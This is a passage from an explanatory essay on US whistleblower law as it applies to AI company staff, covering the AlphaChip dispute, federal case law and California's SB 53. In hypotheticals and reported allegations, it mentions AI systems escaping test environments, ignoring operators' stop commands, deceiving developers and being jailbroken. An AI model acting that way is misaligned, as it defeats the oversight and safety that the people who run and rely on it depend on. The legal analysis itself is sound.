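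The allegations in Chatterjee's lawsuit, *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), describe in unusual detail how his suspicion turned into a belief over about a year.

Chatterjee says that early in 2020 a member of the AlphaChip team told him privately that simulated annealing was beating the new system. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. Chatterjee was suspicious but did not yet believe that Google was breaking the law.

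That summer his own team found that commercial tools were competitive with AlphaChip. They also found fault with the earlier comparisons. More than a third of the runs with one rival tool had failed to finish, and the AlphaChip team had counted these as wins without checking whether the tool was properly installed. It had also run the rival tools on default settings while tuning its own system for each design.

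In September Chatterjee saw emails about a chip-software company that was discussing a $120 million cloud-computing deal with Google and had asked for the test data. Anna Goldie, one of the lead researchers, suggested keeping to an earlier statement that the system had compared favourably overall with the company's own tool. She added that if Google said it did not want to focus on turning the system into a product, the company would "naturally assume" that the system did not compare all that favourably. Chatterjee took this as proof that his colleagues were knowingly misleading a customer. Goldie's suggestion could also be read as an evasive way of letting the customer reach the right conclusion.

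In October Chatterjee told superiors that Google could face fraud charges. In a memorandum the next month, he set out the test results and asked for a discussion. He chose not to allege wrongdoing because an investigation would be slow and might leak. In the argument that followed, Eli Collins, a vice president, wrote that he saw no cheating, only researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them. Collins also defended Chatterjee's side as "rationally worried" about overselling to a partner. In March 2021 a further study by Chatterjee's team found that annealing did about as well as the other method on most designs and better on crowded ones. A member of the AlphaChip team reproduced the results.

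Google disciplined Chatterjee in 2021. He and others wrote a paper making the case against AlphaChip, and in 2022 a committee at Google refused to let them publish it because it judged that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Scientific papers are normally held to that standard, but an employee needs far less evidence to raise a concern. Chatterjee then said he would take the matter to the chief executive and the board, and Google fired him in March 2022.

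*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) gives the other side. It quotes a sworn declaration by a Google investigator, who said Chatterjee had told her that he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". The paper treats this as an admission that he had no reason to suspect fraud.

That conclusion goes too far, because fraud requires deliberate deception. Test results can show that a claim is false without showing that anybody knew it was, so a person with good evidence of an error could honestly say he had no evidence of fraud. But the remark is hard to reconcile with Chatterjee's own complaint, which describes the September emails as revealing his colleagues' knowledge "in unmistakable terms".

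A California judge, Frederick Chung, considered the case in July 2023. Google argued that the dispute was "a disagreement between scientists" and therefore an internal matter. Chung replied that this argument assumed an internal matter could never also be a report of suspected law-breaking, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). In a tentative ruling, he let the whistleblower and wrongful-termination claims continue, although Google had earlier won dismissal of other claims. Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)* records that the court denied Google's motion.

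At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. Chung therefore did not decide whether Google had broken the law, or whether Chatterjee had reasonable cause to believe it had. But he rejected the idea that a dispute about test results is automatically too scientific for whistleblower law, which matters for anyone whose evidence is an evaluation.

### Was Chatterjee right about the chips?

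Scientists still disagree about whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. In the main outside test, a group at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that older methods did as well as AlphaChip or better. Goldie and colleagues object that the group never ran their method properly. They say it skipped pre-training, the method's main advantage, in which the system first practises on other chips. They also say the group used 26 processes to gather experience where Google had used 512, stopped the training too early and tested on outdated chip designs. They add that Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own chips, and that in a blind comparison on 20 designs in May 2020, the system beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied.

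The San Diego group reran its tests to meet these objections, using a pre-trained version that Google had released, 256 processes, twice the suggested amount of training and more modern designs. The revised version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports that simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with far less computing power. It adds that Google's data and code were not fully available as of November 2025, and it leaves some questions about pre-training open. Google's use of AlphaChip in its own products shows that the layouts work, but not that another method would have done worse.

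Scientific publishers have not settled the dispute either. *Nature* published the AlphaChip paper in 2021, attached a warning to it in September 2023, and the next day withdrew an admiring commentary by Andrew Kahng, a leader of the San Diego group (Retraction Watch, *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, 2023). Kahng had changed his mind after learning more about the methods. A year later *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum, and Goldie and colleagues quote one of its editors as saying that little needed correcting. A prominent critique by Igor Markov now carries a notice because its publisher is investigating his disclosures. Markov had helped to write the paper that Google's committee rejected, and he works for a company that sells competing software.

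If specialists with years to run experiments can't agree, Chatterjee could hardly have been certain in 2020. But he had repeated test results that contradicted a public claim, and one of the claim's supporters later reproduced some of them. Such results are a good reason to ask a company to correct or qualify what it has said, but a much weaker reason to accuse named colleagues of fraud.

### The warnings nobody remembers

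How much evidence these people needed also depends on what they asked for. In their first call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers wanted to delay the launch until noon or the afternoon. Miller wanted a second person in each car. Chatterjee's team recommended telling the chip-software company that its own tool was competitive. Losing a few hours matters much less than losing a shuttle, so even a modest chance of disaster justifies the delay. The 53°F limit was a bigger request, since Mulloy feared it would delay launches for months, and he was entitled to ask for better reasons before accepting a permanent rule. But he could have put off that argument and still waited for a warmer day.

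But people remember Boisjoly and Miller because the disasters happened, so Challenger and Uber don't show that engineers who warn of disaster are usually right. If NASA had waited for warmer weather and flown safely, nobody would have known that the delay had saved seven lives. Boisjoly might have been remembered, if at all, for delaying a launch because of soot, and Mulloy would have had a 25th successful flight to cite.

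Judging warnings by what followed them can be badly misleading. Suppose engineers give 400 warnings and managers ignore them all. Half the warnings concern a real danger, each with a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, and the other half concern no danger. We would expect 20 disasters. Someone who studied only the disasters would find a sound warning before every one and might conclude that warnings are always right. If they counted all 400 warnings, they would find that only 5% came true and might conclude that engineers usually raise false alarms. Both conclusions would be wrong, because half of the warnings were sound, even though 180 of those 200 were not followed by a disaster.

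A company that wanted to know how far to trust its engineers' warnings would therefore have to record every warning when it was made, along with the grounds for it, rather than rely on famous cases. It would also have to look at the accidents that nobody had warned about.

Many warnings about AI have no clear outcome. Nathan Labenz, the podcast host who interviewed Koch, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He took concerns about the company's safety testing to its board, and OpenAI removed him from the testing programme. GPT-4's release without a catastrophe doesn't show that the testing was adequate, just as 24 successful launches didn't show that the seals were. In 2025, Robert Gruendel sued Figure AI over the physical safety of its humanoid robots. His claims are allegations, and an absence of injuries would not show that he had been wrong to worry.

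## How do American courts judge a belief that may be mistaken?

American law can protect an employee whose warning never comes true, because judges look at what the employee had reason to believe when making the report. Much of the case law concerns two federal statutes. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who disclose information that they reasonably believe is evidence of law-breaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or serious waste of public money, or of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud or a breach of securities rules.

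Neither statute would help our tester much, since the tester works for a private employer and has no evidence of fraud. But lawmakers have reused the statutes' language. Senator Grassley's AI bill would cover a "substantial and specific danger", and California's SB 53 uses a close variant of that phrase, so the older rulings are a good guide to how judges may read the newer texts.

Judges usually split a reasonable belief into a subjective part, that the employee actually believed what they reported, and an objective part, that the belief was reasonable given what the employee knew. A tester who invents a worry to delay a rival's project fails the subjective part, even if the evidence looks alarming. A tester who is sincerely frightened by a log they never read properly will probably fail the objective part. The employee "does not have to be correct", according to *Whistleblower Protections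 for Federal Employees* (2010), a guide from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals.

The Administrative Review Board decided *Sylvester v. Parexel International* in 2011. Theresa Neuschafer was a research nurse at Parexel, a company that tests drugs for manufacturers. According to her complaint, she noticed in March 2006 that four patients' charts lacked the times of their cognitive tests, and a colleague filled the gaps with the current time. The study's coordinator told her it was "no big deal". Kathy Sylvester, a manager responsible for accurate trial records, had watched this happen and reported it as false data. She later reported false times for blood samples as well. Parexel fired both women that summer and told Sylvester that she was "not a team player".

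A Labor Department judge dismissed their claims, partly because they had not reported an actual breach of the fraud laws. The Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals within the department, reversed that decision. It held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report a reasonable belief that turns out to be mistaken. The Act also protects a report about a violation that has not yet happened if the employee reasonably believes, based on known facts, that it is likely to happen.

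The Board went further and held that employees need not show the elements of fraud, such as intent, importance to investors or financial loss. Some courts had expected a report to at least approximate those elements. The Board thought that requirement would defeat the purpose of a law meant to catch fraud early, though it accepted that some complaints might be too trivial to qualify. Satrajit Chatterjee's difficulty at Google was that test results can show a claim is false without showing that anyone knew it. That would matter much less under the Board's reading, but he would still have to show that he really believed his colleagues were committing fraud.

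An employee who sues must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that they made a protected report. This means proving that they believed there was wrongdoing and that their belief was reasonable. They don't have to prove the wrongdoing itself.

### Why agreement among colleagues was not enough

John White, a civilian education officer at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, dealt with the colleges that taught courses there. In 1992 the Air Force was introducing new quality standards for such colleges. At a meeting that May, White said the standards were too burdensome and would lead to fewer courses. His supervisor lost confidence in his support for the standards and moved him to an administrative job for 120 days at the same pay.

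White claimed he had disclosed gross mismanagement. The Merit Systems Protection Board agreed that his belief was reasonable because he knew the programme well and other employees in similar positions shared his opinion. Janice Lachance, who ran the federal personnel office, appealed on the government's behalf to the Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions.

In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit rejected the Merit Systems Protection Board's reasoning and set out the disinterested observer test. A judge must ask whether a disinterested observer with the important facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee" could reasonably see the government's actions as evidence of gross mismanagement. Congress wrote this test into the Whistleblower Protection Act in 2012.

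Colleagues who agree may all have heard the same rumour, or may all dislike the same extra work. The Federal Circuit therefore wanted the Board to examine the programme itself and consider whether White and his supporters had a personal interest in the outcome. Their testimony could still be relevant, but it could not settle the matter. In *White v. Lachance*, a brief urging the Supreme Court not to hear White's appeal, the Department of Justice drew a helpful comparison with police searches. A judge can't find probable cause for a search merely because several officers share a suspicion, and must look at the facts behind it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

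The same reasoning applies to an AI company. If six evaluators think a model is dangerous because one of them said so, there is only one person's evidence. But if each of them has run the tests, a judge could give weight to all six sets of results.

The word "could" in the test helps employees. It is enough that a reasonable observer could reach the employee's conclusion, even if the judge disagrees with it or most observers would not reach it. Our tester's colleague thinks two of the three attack plans would fail, but that disagreement alone does not defeat the tester's claim.

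Other passages in the ruling were less favorable to whistleblowers. The court wrote that the Act is "not a weapon in arguments over policy", and that a review should start by presuming that officials do their jobs properly unless there is "irrefragable" (impossible to refute) proof otherwise. White objected that no employee could overcome such a presumption. When his case returned to the Federal Circuit, *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004) confirmed that whistleblowers do not need irrefragable proof.

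### Rumour and the need to check

Facts are "readily ascertainable" if the employee could easily have found them out. A police officer in Washington, D.C., lost his case over what that phrase means.

In 2004 Sean McLaughlin and several other police officers wanted off-duty work as guards at Gallery Place, a new shopping mall. But the police department supplied officers on overtime, at the mall's expense. McLaughlin heard that senior officers had forced the mall to accept this by telling its manager it would otherwise get no police at all. He and some of the others went to the union, whose lawyer wrote to the mayor accusing the department of breaking the law. The department later disciplined McLaughlin for unauthorised off-duty work. A jury decided that this was retaliation and awarded him $12,665.

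In *Freeman v. District of Columbia* (2012), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals took away the award. It applied the disinterested observer test, which it had borrowed for the city's own whistleblower law. McLaughlin could not say who had told him about the threat, and he had not asked his supervisors or the officer in charge of such assignments how the arrangement had come about. A lieutenant had also given him an innocent explanation, that his application was on hold during an investigation into earlier off-duty work. Meanwhile, the department had approved several officers who were not under investigation, which it would be unlikely to have done if it wanted to keep off-duty officers out of the mall.

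The trial judge thought the jury could count facts McLaughlin did not know but could easily have discovered. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals said this would turn the law into a lottery, in which people make unsupported accusations and win if the facts happen to bear them out. In its view, judges consider easily discoverable facts to catch employees who ignored evidence against their suspicion. Such facts can therefore weaken a claim, but an employee who never looked for them can't use them to support it.

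Under the 2004 ruling in White's case, an agency can't defeat an employee's claim with information that the employee could not reasonably have obtained at the time. The Federal Circuit also disregarded later reports on the education programme, whether they praised or criticised it, except where they reflected information already available to White.

Timing counted against Billy Robin, another of the Washington officers, who admitted that he had not heard about the alleged pressure on the mall until after the union's letter and a television broadcast about it. The court held that an employee must hold the belief when making the report. A tester who reports a danger before finding evidence for it might therefore be unable to rely on that evidence.

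These rulings suggest what an employee at an AI company should check before alleging wrongdoing. In the Anthropic incidents, an employee would have had a weaker claim, even with a correct suspicion, if they had relied on Claude Opus 4.7's remark that its target was real without looking up the company or asking whether the test had internet access. Facts in another team's restricted files are different, because they are hardly within easy reach of an employee who would have to break access rules to see them. It is less clear what judges would expect of someone who could get the answer only by asking the manager they suspect.

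Employees who are expected to check a belief also shouldn't have to conduct an investigation. McLaughlin failed because he had an anonymous story and no apparent interest in testing it. Our tester has the transcripts and the prompt and has already heard a colleague's objections, which is far more than McLaughlin had.

### What training and experience add

Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, judges assess an employee's belief from the viewpoint of an outsider who knows the facts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, they instead imagine a reasonable person in the same circumstances "with the same training and experience" as the employee, as the Administrative Review Board explained in the Parexel case. For example, a nurse who records test times would know why an invented time matters, while an accountant reading the same chart might see only a late entry.

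This can lower the standard for people with little training. The Board cited a Pennsylvania ruling that an employee with limited education had reasonably relied on what the employer said, although a legal expert in the same position might have faced a higher standard. A Texas court had held that the Act does not require whistleblowers to have any specific expertise.

Expertise can count against an employee who should have known better. In a case that the Federal Circuit cited in *Lachance*, a Treasury Department examiner's experience helped make the examiner's claim untenable. An experienced AI evaluator might likewise struggle to defend a report that a model had stolen a real password, if any evaluator would have recognised the password as a fake planted for the test. A contractor in the first week of the job could more reasonably make that mistake. But the experienced evaluator would also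 find it easier to persuade a judge that a line in an attack plan was alarming, even if it meant nothing to a layperson.

Judges have been less forgiving about gaps in employees' knowledge of the law, and few evaluators have legal training. Senn (2024) argues in *More Accommodation, Less Technicality For Workplace Whistleblowers* that many federal courts expect ordinary employees to know obscure legal details. In one of his examples, an employer refuses a pregnant woman leave and fires her for complaining. The family-leave law doesn't cover her because her workplace has 45 employees, fewer than the required 50. Senn writes that many courts would hold that it was unreasonable for her to believe the refusal was illegal. He would have judges ask whether a reasonable layperson would have found, understood and correctly applied the rule before complaining. He identifies the same problem under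 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and several other statutes.

The federal appeals court in New York ruled against an engineer for a related reason in Nielsen v. AECOM (2014). He had complained that fire-safety designs were going through without proper review. The court found the Administrative Review Board's approach in the Parexel case persuasive, but it did not think he could reasonably see this as fraud against shareholders. An AI tester who tried to fit a worry about cyberattacks into the same Act would have a similar problem, because even an entirely reasonable belief in the danger might not make it reasonable to believe there was fraud.

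### Teresa Chambers and the parkway

Teresa Chambers became chief of the US Park Police in 2002. In 2003, the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force. Chambers thought this left too few officers to keep the public safe, and she said so to a Washington Post reporter that November. The article, published on 2 December, reported her as saying that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four.

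That evening her supervisor restricted her contact with the press. Within three days he put her on leave, and later that month he proposed to remove her. The Interior Department fired her in July 2004. One of its charges was that she had made public remarks about security in the parks and on the parkways.

Chambers argued that she had disclosed a danger to public safety. In 2006 a majority of the Merit Systems Protection Board decided that she had merely disagreed with a policy, and that this could qualify for protection only if no reasonable person could defend the policy. The Federal Circuit held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008) that this was the wrong test. The Board had taken it from White's case, which was about gross mismanagement, but the Act lists a danger to public health or safety as a separate ground. The court recognised that almost any decision about a police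 budget involves some risk to somebody, but it did not think Congress meant to treat every such danger as a matter of policy.

The court then named three factors for deciding whether a danger is "substantial and specific": how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how serious its consequences would be. Likelihood and timing determine whether the danger is specific, and the consequences determine whether it is substantial.

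The case went back to the Board, whose two members could not agree on whether any of Chambers's statements qualified. It then returned to the Federal Circuit, which held in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) that the Act protected her statement about the parkway. An increase in accidents is a serious danger, and this one was not speculative because it had already happened. Chambers had also given a precise cause, the cut from four officers to two.

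She had no study showing that the missing officers caused the accidents, and heavier traffic or worse weather might have caused them instead. The Federal Circuit asked only whether her belief about the cause was reasonable. It relied on her expertise in public safety, her knowledge of the area, and her supervisor's acknowledgement that changing the number of officers on patrol could affect traffic safety. Many employees at AI companies are in a similar position when they have seen a model's behaviour get worse after a change in training but have not run the experiment that would prove the cause.

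The Act did not protect everything Chambers said. She told the reporter that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, and the court found that this figure revealed no danger. The court didn't decide whether the Act covered her vaguer remark that there were no longer enough officers to protect the city's green spaces. A warning can therefore contain both protected and unprotected statements, and an employee who adds confidential details unrelated to the danger may be punished for disclosing them.

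In January 2011, the Merit Systems Protection Board found in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* that the department would not have acted against Chambers without her protected statements. The Board ordered the department to cancel her removal, so she won her job back six and a half years after losing it.

### Dangers that courts found too remote

Most warnings about AI concern harm that has not yet happened, whereas Chambers could point to past accidents. In Herman v. Department of Justice (1999), the Federal Circuit held that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify. Two years earlier, in Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Merit Systems Protection Board excluded any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing.

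Read literally, the phrase from Herman would exclude nearly every safety warning, because a danger is something that may happen later. In 2008 the Federal Circuit made it more workable by treating the question as a matter of degree. A harm likely in the near future should qualify much more readily than one likely only in the distant future. But a disclosure should have no protection if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions".

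The court quoted a 1978 Senate report that gives an example on each side. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment would not be protected, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would be. The Federal Circuit case *Chianelli v. Environmental Protection Agency* resembles the first example. Relying partly on *Lachance*, an administrative judge found that an agency employee's differences with regional management were solely about environmental policy and decided that he had not made his case.

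In 2010, the Federal Circuit listed warnings that had succeeded. Some employees had reported harm that had already occurred, like the worker who coughed up blood because of sandblasting at an Air Force facility. Others described a situation likely to cause harm soon. A designer of body armour said real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the ones the Army had told him to design for, so soldiers who relied on the armour could be killed or maimed. An employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without the right education and experience in charge of safety, and gave enough detail for her case to proceed.

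In another case, the Merit Systems Protection Board considered a medical professional's warning about poor security at a hospital. He had listed particular failings and linked them to at least two incidents in which patients threatened staff with serious injury. The Board found that the prospect of injury was serious enough. The near misses made the danger specific, much as Robbie Miller tried to make the danger at Uber specific by counting dents and near misses.

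The armour designer's case is probably the closest to an AI evaluator's. He compared what a product could withstand with what it would face in use, and found a gap. An evaluator makes the same kind of comparison by showing that a safeguard stops simple jailbreaks but fails against one already circulating online. The claim that "this model could be misused" is closer to the complaint about the Environmental Protection Agency.

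### Policy disagreements and debatable judgements

White lost his case in 2004, twelve years after the meeting at which he had spoken up. The Federal Circuit rejected the government's argument that criticism of a lawful policy can never be protected. But it held that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if the mistake is "not debatable among reasonable people". White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 colleges, but at least 50 colleges had taken part in the programme. The Air Force had ended the programme by 1996, after one of its own reports found that the benefits were insignificant compared with the cost and workload. But both the report's author and White's lawyer conceded that reasonable experts could have disagreed.

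The 2004 ruling restored some weight to colleagues' opinions. In 1999 White could not prove that his belief was reasonable by showing that others shared it, but by 2004 he needed evidence of broad agreement that the policy was a mistake. Thirteen colleges out of 50 or more were too few.

This makes the standard for gross mismanagement very hard to meet. The employee must reasonably believe that no reasonable person would defend the decision, and that belief is rarely reasonable in a field where specialists disagree about what the tests mean. Anthropic's decision to release the version of Mythos 5 without the exercises in accepting limits would probably not have qualified, because there was so little evidence against it at the time.

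A debatable technical judgement can still qualify for protection on other grounds. The Federal Circuit said in a footnote that its requirement doesn't apply to alleged breaches of the law, since an employee may reasonably believe that a breach occurred even when the point is debatable. Similarly, under the *Chambers* rulings, a warning about danger does not lose protection because it also criticises a policy, or because the policy was carefully considered. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, several courts have said that a judge should not dismiss a claim without a hearing if reasonable people could disagree about whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

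How employees describe a concern can therefore matter as much as how sure they are of it. If our tester reports that the company's framework should define "significant" help more strictly, the report is an argument about policy. It is a warning about a danger if the tester reports that the model wrote plans for attacking a water utility in 3 of 40 runs and that the company will release it in eight days, even though the remedy might be the same stricter definition. It would still be a warning if the managers thought, perhaps rightly, that the benefits of release outweighed the risk.

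### A likely harm and an immense one

The three factors are harder to apply when they conflict. Suppose an engineer working on an AI system that manages a country's electricity grid has two worries. The first is that the system keeps postponing transformer maintenance, which the engineer thinks has an 80% chance of causing failures in about ten years, killing some 50 people. The second is that a faulty sensor will cause the system to shut down the whole grid for weeks during next month's storms, killing a million people. The engineer thinks the chance of this is 1 in 10,000.

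Someone who multiplied the chance of each disaster by the number of deaths would get 40 expected deaths for the transformers and 100 for the shutdown, and would take both seriously. A judge who followed the 2008 ruling closely might protect neither report. The transformer failures are likely and serious but far in the future. The shutdown could happen soon and would be catastrophic, but it depends on an improbable combination of events. Because a danger must be both substantial and specific, the scale of the harm from a shutdown doesn't obviously make up for its improbability. The shutdown report has the weaker claim under the court's wording, which would rule out protection for dangers that need improbable conditions but only count distance in time against a report.

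The Senate's example of the nuclear engineer suggests how to report a danger that may not cause harm soon. A reactor with an inadequate cooling system might run for years without an accident, yet the Senate committee thought the engineer's report deserved protection. The report concerned a defect in a particular piece of equipment, and anyone could see how the defect might lead to disaster. The grid engineer could likewise report that the system shut down the whole grid in 3 of 200 simulated storms with a faulty sensor, and that the storm season starts next month. For the transformers, the engineer could list the 40 already overdue for maintenance. That would show a fault that exists today, as Chambers did when she counted two officers where there should have been four, though a judge could still decide that ten years is too long.

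## What must an employee believe under American laws written for AI?

The rulings in those cases protect federal employees and people who report fraud. California's SB 53 is written for AI companies, and it protects some of their staff who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, the governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

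SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026, the legal research group LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). The list has probably grown since, as companies train bigger models and earn more.

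Any employee is protected when reporting a breach of law, but only some are protected when reporting a danger. In both cases, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers, and California's general whistleblower law already used it.

### Reporting a broken law

The general law protects any employee who reports a breach of any law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to deal with it. SB 53 leaves that protection in place and creates duties that an AI company can breach. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and must report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days.

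This helps our tester a lot. Before 2026, skipping the extra tests that the company's framework calls for was only a breach of company policy. For a large frontier developer, it is now a breach of state law, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The manager can still argue that three plans in 40 runs are not significant help, but the tester doesn't have to win that argument. The Federal Circuit has accepted that a federal employee can reasonably believe there was a breach even when the point is debatable, and a California judge might well agree.

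SB 53 also settles whether an employee could report a change like the one Anthropic made to its framework shortly before launching a model. A large frontier developer may change its framework, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change. An employee could therefore report a missing justification, but not the change itself.

Reports of misleading statements are harder to justify, because SB 53 excuses a false statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The employee needs some grounds to think the company was dishonest or careless. That standard is still easier to meet than the one Satrajit Chatterjee faced at Google, because a careless false statement can violate SB 53 without being fraud.

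### Reporting a danger

To report a danger that involves no breach of law, a person must be a "covered employee", roughly someone whose job concerns AI safety. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work on a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

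Only three kinds of incident count. In the first, the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human supervision and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user.

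This means our tester's report doesn't count as a warning of danger. The tester fears that a human attacker will use the model's plans against a water utility. SB 53 counts expert help only with the listed weapons, and it counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. As LawAI points out, a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't qualify at any scale. The company might even use this gap to answer the tester's report that it broke its framework. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the company could argue that a clause about helping human attackers isn't part of it. A judge would have to decide whether the clause counts.

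A colleague who tests models for help with chemical weapons would be dealing with a kind of danger the laws cover, but would still need to reasonably believe that there is a risk of harm above a certain size. Suppose this colleague is only 70% confident that a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, because the test may be flawed. If the model does, the colleague sees a 3% chance that someone will use its help in an attack, and a 40% chance that such an attack would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Multiplying the three figures gives about a 0.8% chance of an attack that harmful.

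The colleague only has to believe that the risk exists, not that the disaster will happen. They are 70% confident that the risk exists. The other two figures describe the size of the risk, which is 1.2% if the model has the ability. SB 53 sets a minimum for the harm but not for its probability, so it is unclear whether a 1.2% risk is "material". If California judges borrow the factors from Teresa Chambers's case, they will also consider how likely and how soon the harm is, and some might find 1.2% too remote.

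### Thirty deaths, or two hundred

SB 53's casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough, but exactly 50 casualties would not. Suppose the colleague's best guess is that a nerve-agent attack would kill 30 people. Thirty deaths alone would be too few, but if the toll could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 200, there is some risk of more than 50 casualties, and the colleague can report that risk. The report clearly fails if the attack could not harm more than 50 people, for instance because the gas could fill only one small room.

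Another tester works on a model that controls hospital equipment and sometimes ignores its operators' commands to stop. The tester expects this to happen once in each of 40 hospitals over two years, killing about five patients each time. This danger probably doesn't count, even though the deaths would total 200 and evading a user's control is on the list, because no single incident would kill more than about five people. LawAI warns of this kind of case, in which one model threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times.

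A lawyer could argue that releasing the faulty model is itself the single incident. If judges accepted that, nearly any series of deaths from one model would qualify, and "single" would exclude very little. The tester would do better to find out whether the fault could affect many hospitals at once, for example after a bad update that reaches all 40 on the same night.

The threshold would also have mattered in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Four advocacy groups that are suing AI companies for unfair competition allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment, and that the company didn't discover the break-in until days later (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). An escape and an unsupervised cyberattack are both on the list, but a covered employee who foresaw the break-in would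 also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the attack could cause over $1 billion in damage or seriously harm more than 50 people. That belief would be much harder to support than a warning that the agents could escape.

### Is the threshold too high?

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the threshold "too high a standard to meet" and says that the law, unlike standard whistleblower law, requires more than a good-faith belief. The complaint about good faith is weak, since many American laws, including California's general whistleblower law, already require reasonable grounds. The complaint about the threshold is stronger, because an evaluator who knows a great deal about what a model can do may still know very little about how many people an attacker would kill with it.

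Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and confidence that they could prove how much damage would follow. SB 53 doesn't require proof, or even a belief that the damage will happen. But it does require employees to estimate casualties, and those who aren't sure they can may stay silent.

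The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thought the danger clause was too vague. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they objected to the "inherently subjective nature" of the clause's terms. They wanted a bright line and argued that existing law, which protects reports of illegal acts, was enough. They also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, but that Act is about fraud.

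The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill's supporters disagreed about how narrow it should be. Oakland Privacy and the Signals Network, a group that represents whistleblowers, regretted the limits in the final text. But Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, said that protecting too many people might lead to more abuse of the protection, and that the drafters took companies' concern for trade secrets seriously. The Assembly committee's analysis defends the list of incidents on the ground that each involves an ability that used to require an expert. The state's expert working group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on risks that go beyond those of earlier technologies.

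Gandhi's concern about secrets is a better argument for restricting who can receive reports than for setting a casualty threshold. A confidential report to the state's Attorney General about 30 deaths exposes no more secrets than one about 300. While the bill was pending, LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* suggested protecting good-faith reports of any substantial and specific danger and, if companies worried about secrets, limiting protection to reports made to a secure government office.

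### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if this leads to injury or property damage. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

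The list of these incidents determines whose job qualifies, and a covered employee can report a danger before it has harmed anyone. The San Francisco Public Press incorrectly reported that employees generally have protection only after someone has been hurt, perhaps because most of the incidents involve harm that has already happened.

It is still unclear who qualifies. LawAI suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of weights. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Our chemical-weapons tester would qualify on either reading, but a product engineer who came across the same transcripts probably would not. The engineer could pass the transcripts to a covered colleague, but SB 53 wouldn't protect the engineer for doing so unless the report also concerned a breach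 of law.

Lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53 shortly before it passed, although LawAI thinks some who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are really employees. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch regret that lawmakers also removed outside evaluation organisations, which they consider better placed to oversee models than anyone except insiders. If someone at Irregular, which built Anthropic's test environments, had found the break-ins in the logs, SB 53's danger clause would not have protected them.

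### Honest reports without protection

Large frontier developers must provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee only has to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger of the kind described above or a breach of SB 53's duties. To be protected from retaliation, the employee must have reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI noticed that an employee can therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

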